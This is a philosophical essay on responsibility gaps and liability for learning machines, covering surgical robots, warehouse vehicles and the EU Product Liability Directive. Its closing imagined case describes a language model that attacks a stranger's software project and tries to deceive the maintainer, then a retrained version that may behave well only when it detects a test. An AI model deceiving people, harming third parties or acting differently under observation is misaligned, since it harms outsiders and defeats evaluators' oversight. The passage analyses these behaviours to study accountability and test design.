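The medical ethicists Ranisch and Haltaufderheide imagine such a case in *Verantwortungslose Maschinen?* (2024). A robot removes tumours close to large blood vessels. The patient's breathing keeps moving the organs, and the robot has learned from data on earlier operations to compensate. It determines when, how far and in which direction to move its instruments, which makes some operations possible for the first time. During one operation, the robot moves an instrument and injures an artery. The surgeon set the goal of the operation but could not predict, control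 or correct the movement, and neither the manufacturer nor the programmers could foresee it.

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide do not count every accident with a robot as a responsibility gap. The da Vinci surgical system has had thousands of malfunctions worldwide, but a technical failure or an operating error raises no new problem of responsibility. There is also no gap when a driver has to monitor a partly automated car. They warn that manufacturers may even talk of gaps to escape responsibility. In 2024 they thought real gaps were probably still rare, but expected them to become more common.

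In the artery case, they find no suitable candidate for blame. They see little reason to regard present machines as full subjects of responsibility. One person operated the robot, and others developed it, installed it, built its hardware or trained its software on data from several sources. If the error came from distorted training data, no single person stands out as responsible. Studies show that people tend to blame whoever operates a machine or stands close to it, which would often be unfair. Blaming the whole group risks spreading responsibility so thinly that no one bears it.

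On Hubig's account, the hospital and the manufacturer would still have to justify their decision to delegate by saying whether the benefits outweighed the risks, how they had tested the robot and why the surgeon could not stop it. If they have good answers, nobody may be to blame for the injury, just as nobody may be to blame when a patient suffers a rare side effect of a properly prescribed drug. The robot still differs from the drug in a way that matters to the patient, who could have asked a human surgeon why they made the same movement but may find nobody who can explain why the robot did.

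Opacity also affects responsibility for delegating, because people can justify handing over a task only if they know something about the system that will do it. A hospital that cannot find out how a robot was trained can still refuse to use it. If the hospital uses the robot anyway, its ignorance does not excuse it, because it is responsible for taking a risk it could not assess and has to justify doing so.

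The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued in 2024 that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In his view, many people are responsible for the same harm, and the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. This fits Hubig's picture of a network with many contributors. But whether there is a gap depends partly on what each person is responsible for. If the trainer answers only for the data and the hospital only for the purchase, many people can each be responsible for something while no one is responsible for the injured artery. Kiener's position requires them to be responsible for the harm itself.

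Ranisch and Haltaufderheide propose a different way to reduce the gap. People can take on responsibility as well as have it ascribed to them. Parents, for example, apologise for what their children have done even when they could not have prevented it. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide argue that doctors should do something similar for surgical robots. Following an earlier paper by Kiener, they require at least that a person who takes responsibility be close to the event in space and time and play a relevant part in bringing it about. Doctors meet both conditions, since they are with the patient and decided that the operation was appropriate, whereas programmers meet only the second.

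Ranisch and Haltaufderheide argue that doctors have to answer for a robot's error even when they are not guilty of it, and that this is a professional duty rather than a favour. They are replying to the objection that people readily accept praise for a success and avoid blame for a failure. If someone borrows a friend's car and the engine fails through no fault of theirs, it would be generous of them to help pay for the repair, but the friend could not demand it. A surgeon who shrugs and leaves the operating theatre after the robot's error, by contrast, deserves criticism for that response, though not for the error itself. Answering for the error can include apologising, helping to find the cause and warning colleagues.

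This proposal gives the patient someone to turn to, but it does not settle who is to blame, as Ranisch and Haltaufderheide accept. It also depends on the transparency that Hubig demands. If the manufacturer does not disclose how it trained the robot and what the robot recorded during the operation, the surgeon can apologise for the injury but may be unable to explain it.

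## How responsibility should be shared among makers, operators, users and institutions

Hubig wants transparency, and he also wants the people and organisations around an autonomous system to negotiate who is responsible for what. He calls this arrangement a responsibility network and describes it at the end of his chapter in the volume edited by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić.

The participants have to negotiate which decisions to delegate to the system, how to assign responsibility when someone claims damages, and how people form their expectations of the system while it develops its dispositions. In the warehouse, the manufacturer, the operating company and the workers would discuss how close the vehicle may come to people, who pays after a collision, and whether the vehicle may keep learning from the workers' movements. Hubig hopes such talks will make debates about responsibility precise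 enough for lawmakers to build on.

A contract between the participants can determine who pays, but those who handed over a task must still justify doing so. Hubig says little about unequal bargaining power. If only the manufacturer knows how it trained the vehicle, it can largely dictate the contract's terms. The transparency he demands would inform the workers but would not give them the power to refuse.

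### Trainers, operators and users

Hubig's list of who might be responsible also roughly divides responsibility between individuals and organisations. Individuals may be responsible as participants, like the driver of an autonomous car, or as people whose role includes a duty to supervise. Organisations may be responsible for the system's architecture, its training conditions and the rules for working with it.

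Hubig adds, in a single sentence, that the responsibility of those who train a system depends on the type of learning. He does not explain how, but his description of the three types suggests an answer.

In supervised learning, engineers choose the categories that labellers apply to the data. A labeller who carelessly marks a worker as a pallet is responsible for that mistake. If the categories don't include a crouching person, the labeller can do little about it, and the engineers are responsible for the omission.

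In unsupervised learning, the system forms its own groups from the data. The engineers are responsible for the data they gave it and for how they use the result. Suppose the vehicle's software groups people who move in similar ways, and the engineers treat them as "workers who will step aside". The engineers are responsible for deciding to rely on that grouping near people.

In reinforcement learning, people set the reward. If they reward fast deliveries and penalise only collisions, the vehicle may learn to pass workers as closely as it can. Nobody told it to do this, but the people who set the reward are responsible for not penalising near misses. They are also responsible for the range of situations covered in training, because a strategy that does well in most situations can do badly in a rare one.

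On Hubig's principles, trainers' responsibility changes rather than decreases as a system works out more for itself. They answer less for its individual judgements and more for the conditions under which it learns, including the decision to let it optimise itself.

Today's language models combine these methods. Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually train it on examples of good answers and on rewards. Different teams or companies may carry out each stage, and a business that further trains the finished model for its own purposes takes on a share of the responsibility.

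Hubig notes that people who work with learning machines not only operate them but also help train them. The warehouse workers who stepped aside for months taught the vehicle to brake late. They helped cause the collision, but they did not know what they were teaching the vehicle and could not have prevented it, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. That excuse would not apply to a worker who knew this and trained the vehicle to frighten a colleague.

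A supervisor's share of responsibility depends on the powers the role gives them. A company that asks someone to watch twenty vehicles on a screen, with no means of stopping them in time, has assigned a duty that nobody can fulfil. The company is then responsible for that arrangement, even if its organisation chart names the supervisor.

### Janina Loh's responsibility networks

The term "responsibility network" is older than Hubig's chapter. In *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, the philosopher Janina Loh (2017) traces it to Christian Neuhäuser, who she notes used it in 2014 without defining it closely. Hubig cites neither Loh nor Neuhäuser.

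Loh starts from the capacities that a responsible subject needs, which are communication, autonomy and judgement. These capacities come in degrees, so the participants in a network are responsible to the extent that they have them. In the later paper *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019), Loh describes such networks as very large arrangements that combine several responsibilities. The responsible subjects in them are hard to identify, and the same person may be responsible for one thing while being the authority or the affected party in another.

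Loh's example is road traffic, whose participants include drivers, car owners, manufacturers, programmers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the public. Nobody can be responsible for road traffic as a whole, so Loh divides it into smaller objects of responsibility. Some people are responsible for getting travellers safely to their destinations, others for designing roads and pavements, and others for preparing children and young drivers for traffic. People can be responsible for an autonomous car, and perhaps even towards it, but the car does not bear responsibility itself because humans are better qualified to do so.

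Loh and Hubig therefore agree about present machines but differ about future ones. In *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (2018), the sequel to the first paper, Loh takes up Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's idea that a machine may have capacities "functionally equivalent" to human ones, meaning that they play the same part in moral evaluation. By 2019 Loh can imagine very complex machines that relate to their makers as almost grown-up children relate to their parents. The makers of such a machine might be partly excused, though never completely. Hubig could not accept even a partial excuse, because for him no increase in capacities turns recognising a rule into acknowledging it.

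Loh's method of dividing a large object of responsibility into smaller ones is useful for Hubig's network, which lacks such a method. But it can leave no one responsible for how the parts work together, even if the programmers answer for the software, the owner for maintenance and the council for the road. Hubig would assign that responsibility to an organisation.

### Three ways to simplify liability

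An injured person cannot wait for philosophers to work out who in a network is responsible for what. Early in his chapter, Hubig asks whether simplified ways of assigning responsibility might be justified for practical purposes. At the end he considers three, but endorses none of them outright.

The first is the electronic person. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a legal status that would make them liable for damage they cause. In Hubig's version, everyone in the network would pay into a fund from which the electronic person pays damages. This is a case of as-if responsibility. The victim has a single defendant and a source of money, and need not find out who in the network caused the harm.

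Hubig points out that someone would still have to determine how much each participant pays into the fund. This again raises the question of who contributed what, which the electronic person was supposed to avoid. If everyone pays a flat rate, a careless manufacturer pays no more than a careful one. The fund also does not need a fictional person. German employers already finance statutory accident insurance that pays injured workers regardless of fault. The Parliament itself dropped the idea in 2020, when it recommended that new liability rules start by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality.

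The second option is to widen strict liability, which applies without intent or negligence. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car is liable for the damage it causes even when someone else is driving. Hubig considers extending such liability beyond the "movable things" to which German product liability law then applied. It might even include users, on the principle that those who benefit from a risky system should also bear its risks. Victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless, but holding someone liable under this rule does not establish whether anyone was. The rule can also burden people with little influence over the system, such as a family that benefits from keeping a care robot but may understand nothing about how it was trained.

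The third option is to widen negligence by demanding more precaution and better safeguards. This ties liability to what people did or failed to do, so it is closest to Hubig's idea of responsibility. Hubig recognizes, however, that courts must then work out who was in charge of which precaution, which is the complexity they wanted to avoid.

### What the law now provides

European lawmakers have since chosen a form of the second option. The Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they are not at fault. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's bill is the first comprehensive reform of its product liability law since 1989, according to the parliamentary Lobbyregister (2026). The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung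 über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

The new rules take effect on 9 December. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that consumers will also be able to claim for lost data. According to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), the government's draft covered only products placed on the market from that date, so a warehouse vehicle sold in the summer would remain under the old law.

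Two changes directly address opacity. Manufacturers may have to disclose evidence in court, and in some cases the court will presume what the claimant cannot prove, as the medical technology association BVMed explains in *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Under the directive, for example, a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to produce. It can also do so if the claimant has shown that a defect is likely but the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

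Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of its ability to go on learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Applied to Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap, this means that general foresight is enough for liability, and the manufacturer need not have foreseen the particular collision.

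This still differs from the keeper's liability that Hubig considered because it requires a defect, and a vehicle can injure someone without being defective. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state excludes this defence. Ordinary users are not liable under the directive, but a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

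The directive therefore places most of the burden on makers and suppliers. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) discusses the costs for manufacturers, particularly component makers, and for businesses that become liable for the first time.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue operators as well. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who claim that someone's fault led an AI system to harm them. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so anyone who wants to sue the warehouse company for using the vehicle carelessly must rely on ordinary national law. The reform has the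 least effect on the decision to delegate, which is the part of the network that matters most to Hubig.

### Hubig's proposals for institutions

Hubig thinks liability is only part of the problem, because a court ruling on who pays for a collision does not settle whether a whole industry should organise its work around autonomous vehicles. He thinks the usual bargaining between interest groups can no longer settle that question either. Each group pursues its own interests, such as preserving existing jobs or a company's position in existing markets, while the technology changes the conditions under which these aims made sense.

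Hubig calls for more bodies that evaluate and monitor technical development. They would support legislators and relieve them of their short-term concern with keeping power. Developers and users would discuss system architecture there, in a framework that everyone affected helps to organise. Politicians could, up to a point, cite the results to justify their decisions. Hubig names the Chemie-Stiftung Sozialpartner-Akademie, an institute that chemical industry employers and unions jointly support, as a small-scale model.

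Hubig also wants stronger basic income security. People who fear for their livelihood have to judge every new system by what it does to their own job. A secure minimum income would give them some independence and time to adapt, which would make them better able to take part in decisions about the technology. The argument is plausible, but he offers no evidence that people with secure incomes judge technology more impartially.

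The third proposal is the channel of parallel communication through which users can raise questions while they work. Hubig wants it to cover more than operating problems, so a warehouse worker could also ask why the vehicle puts speed before distance, how the company plans to develop it and what training the worker will need. Users would become participants who can object, rather than a source of data. The channel would need someone at the other end with the knowledge to answer and the authority to change something.

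Hubig says one need not be a technocrat to want such bodies, but the worry about technocracy deserves a fuller reply. Unlike legislators, a committee of experts and associations cannot be voted out. If legislators merely adopt its recommendations, relieving them of short-term pressure may also relieve them of responsibility. Under Hubig's own principle, the bodies can advise, but legislators who follow the advice must justify doing so.

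Hubig also helped to develop a tool that such bodies could use. He co-wrote the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a project led by the electrical engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung. It breaks each value down into criteria, the criteria into indicators, and the indicators into things an assessor can observe. One criterion for transparency is disclosure of where the data came from. An indicator for this is whether the developer has documented the data's origin, with answers ranging from comprehensive records to none. Each value then receives a rating, like the letter on an energy label. VDE built on this approach in VDE SPEC 90012 (2022), a specification for describing the trustworthiness of AI systems.

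Such a rating gives the participants in a network something definite to discuss, but someone still has to decide which rating is good enough for a care robot or a warehouse vehicle and defend that decision.

### Whether networks dilute responsibility

Critics may reply that sharing responsibility among makers, operators, users and committees makes matters worse, because each can assume that another has dealt with a problem.

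Loh gives a reason to take this worry seriously. People use the concept of responsibility to bring order to situations with many participants and unclear hierarchies, but Loh doubts it can do this unless they say explicitly who is responsible.

Hubig is open to this criticism because much of what he proposes is discussion, and people can discuss a problem without settling who has to deal with it.

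Hubig's older work on institutions already describes the roles that a responsibility network lacks. Each role has defined duties and powers, so one person knows that a problem is theirs. The network could require a named person for each important risk, with the authority to stop the system. It could also hold the organisation responsible for choosing that person and giving them enough time, because otherwise the named person would become a scapegoat.

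### An imagined case

Hubig's seven questions can be applied to a language model that can act on a computer, though he does not discuss such a case. Suppose a company has developed the model, and a public institute tests how well it can attack software. For the test, the company has switched off the model's safeguards and the institute has given it internet access. The model then acts against a real software project and tries to deceive its maintainer, who notices before any damage is done.

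Hubig's first question, who is responsible, has two serious candidates. The other six produce different answers for each.

| Question | The company as developer | The institute as tester |
|---|---|---|
| For what? | The model's dispositions and what it tells testers about them | Running the test with these settings and access to outsiders |
| In which domain? | Moral and economic | Moral and political |
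| By what standards? | Honesty and avoiding harm to third parties | Containing a risky experiment |
| Before whom? | The maintainer, customers and the public | The maintainer, the government and parliament |
| For what time? | The past training and the training of later models | This test and the design of later ones |
| Over what area? | Wherever people use the model | The test and every system it could reach |

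Neither the company nor the institute can excuse itself by pointing to the other. The company is responsible for how it trained the model, even if it did not foresee this particular software project. It also shares responsibility for the test conditions because it switched off the safeguards. The institute did not train the model, but people test a model's cyber abilities because it might do something dangerous, so they have to reckon with that possibility when they connect it to the internet. Both could foresee this general kind of event, which leaves little room for a responsibility gap.

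Since no harm was done, there is little question of compensation. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment and can still expect an explanation.

The model itself is the most interesting candidate. Suppose it answers, when asked separately, that attacking a stranger's project would be harmful, yet it attacks again when the institute repeats the test. This would fit Hubig's distinction closely, because the model could recognise a rule without letting it govern what it did. It would not prove that machines can never acknowledge a rule, since people also act against principles they sincerely profess. But a person who did this would owe the maintainer an explanation and would have to accept criticism. Treating the model as responsible would achieve little, because it has no money and the company controls its training.

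The company might then train a new version that attacks less often but whose output more often mentions that it is being tested. The new version could have better dispositions, or it could behave better only when it detects a test. The company would have to find out which before citing the lower attack rate as evidence that it had corrected the problem, and the institute would have to design tests that distinguish the two cases without exposing another outsider to the risk.
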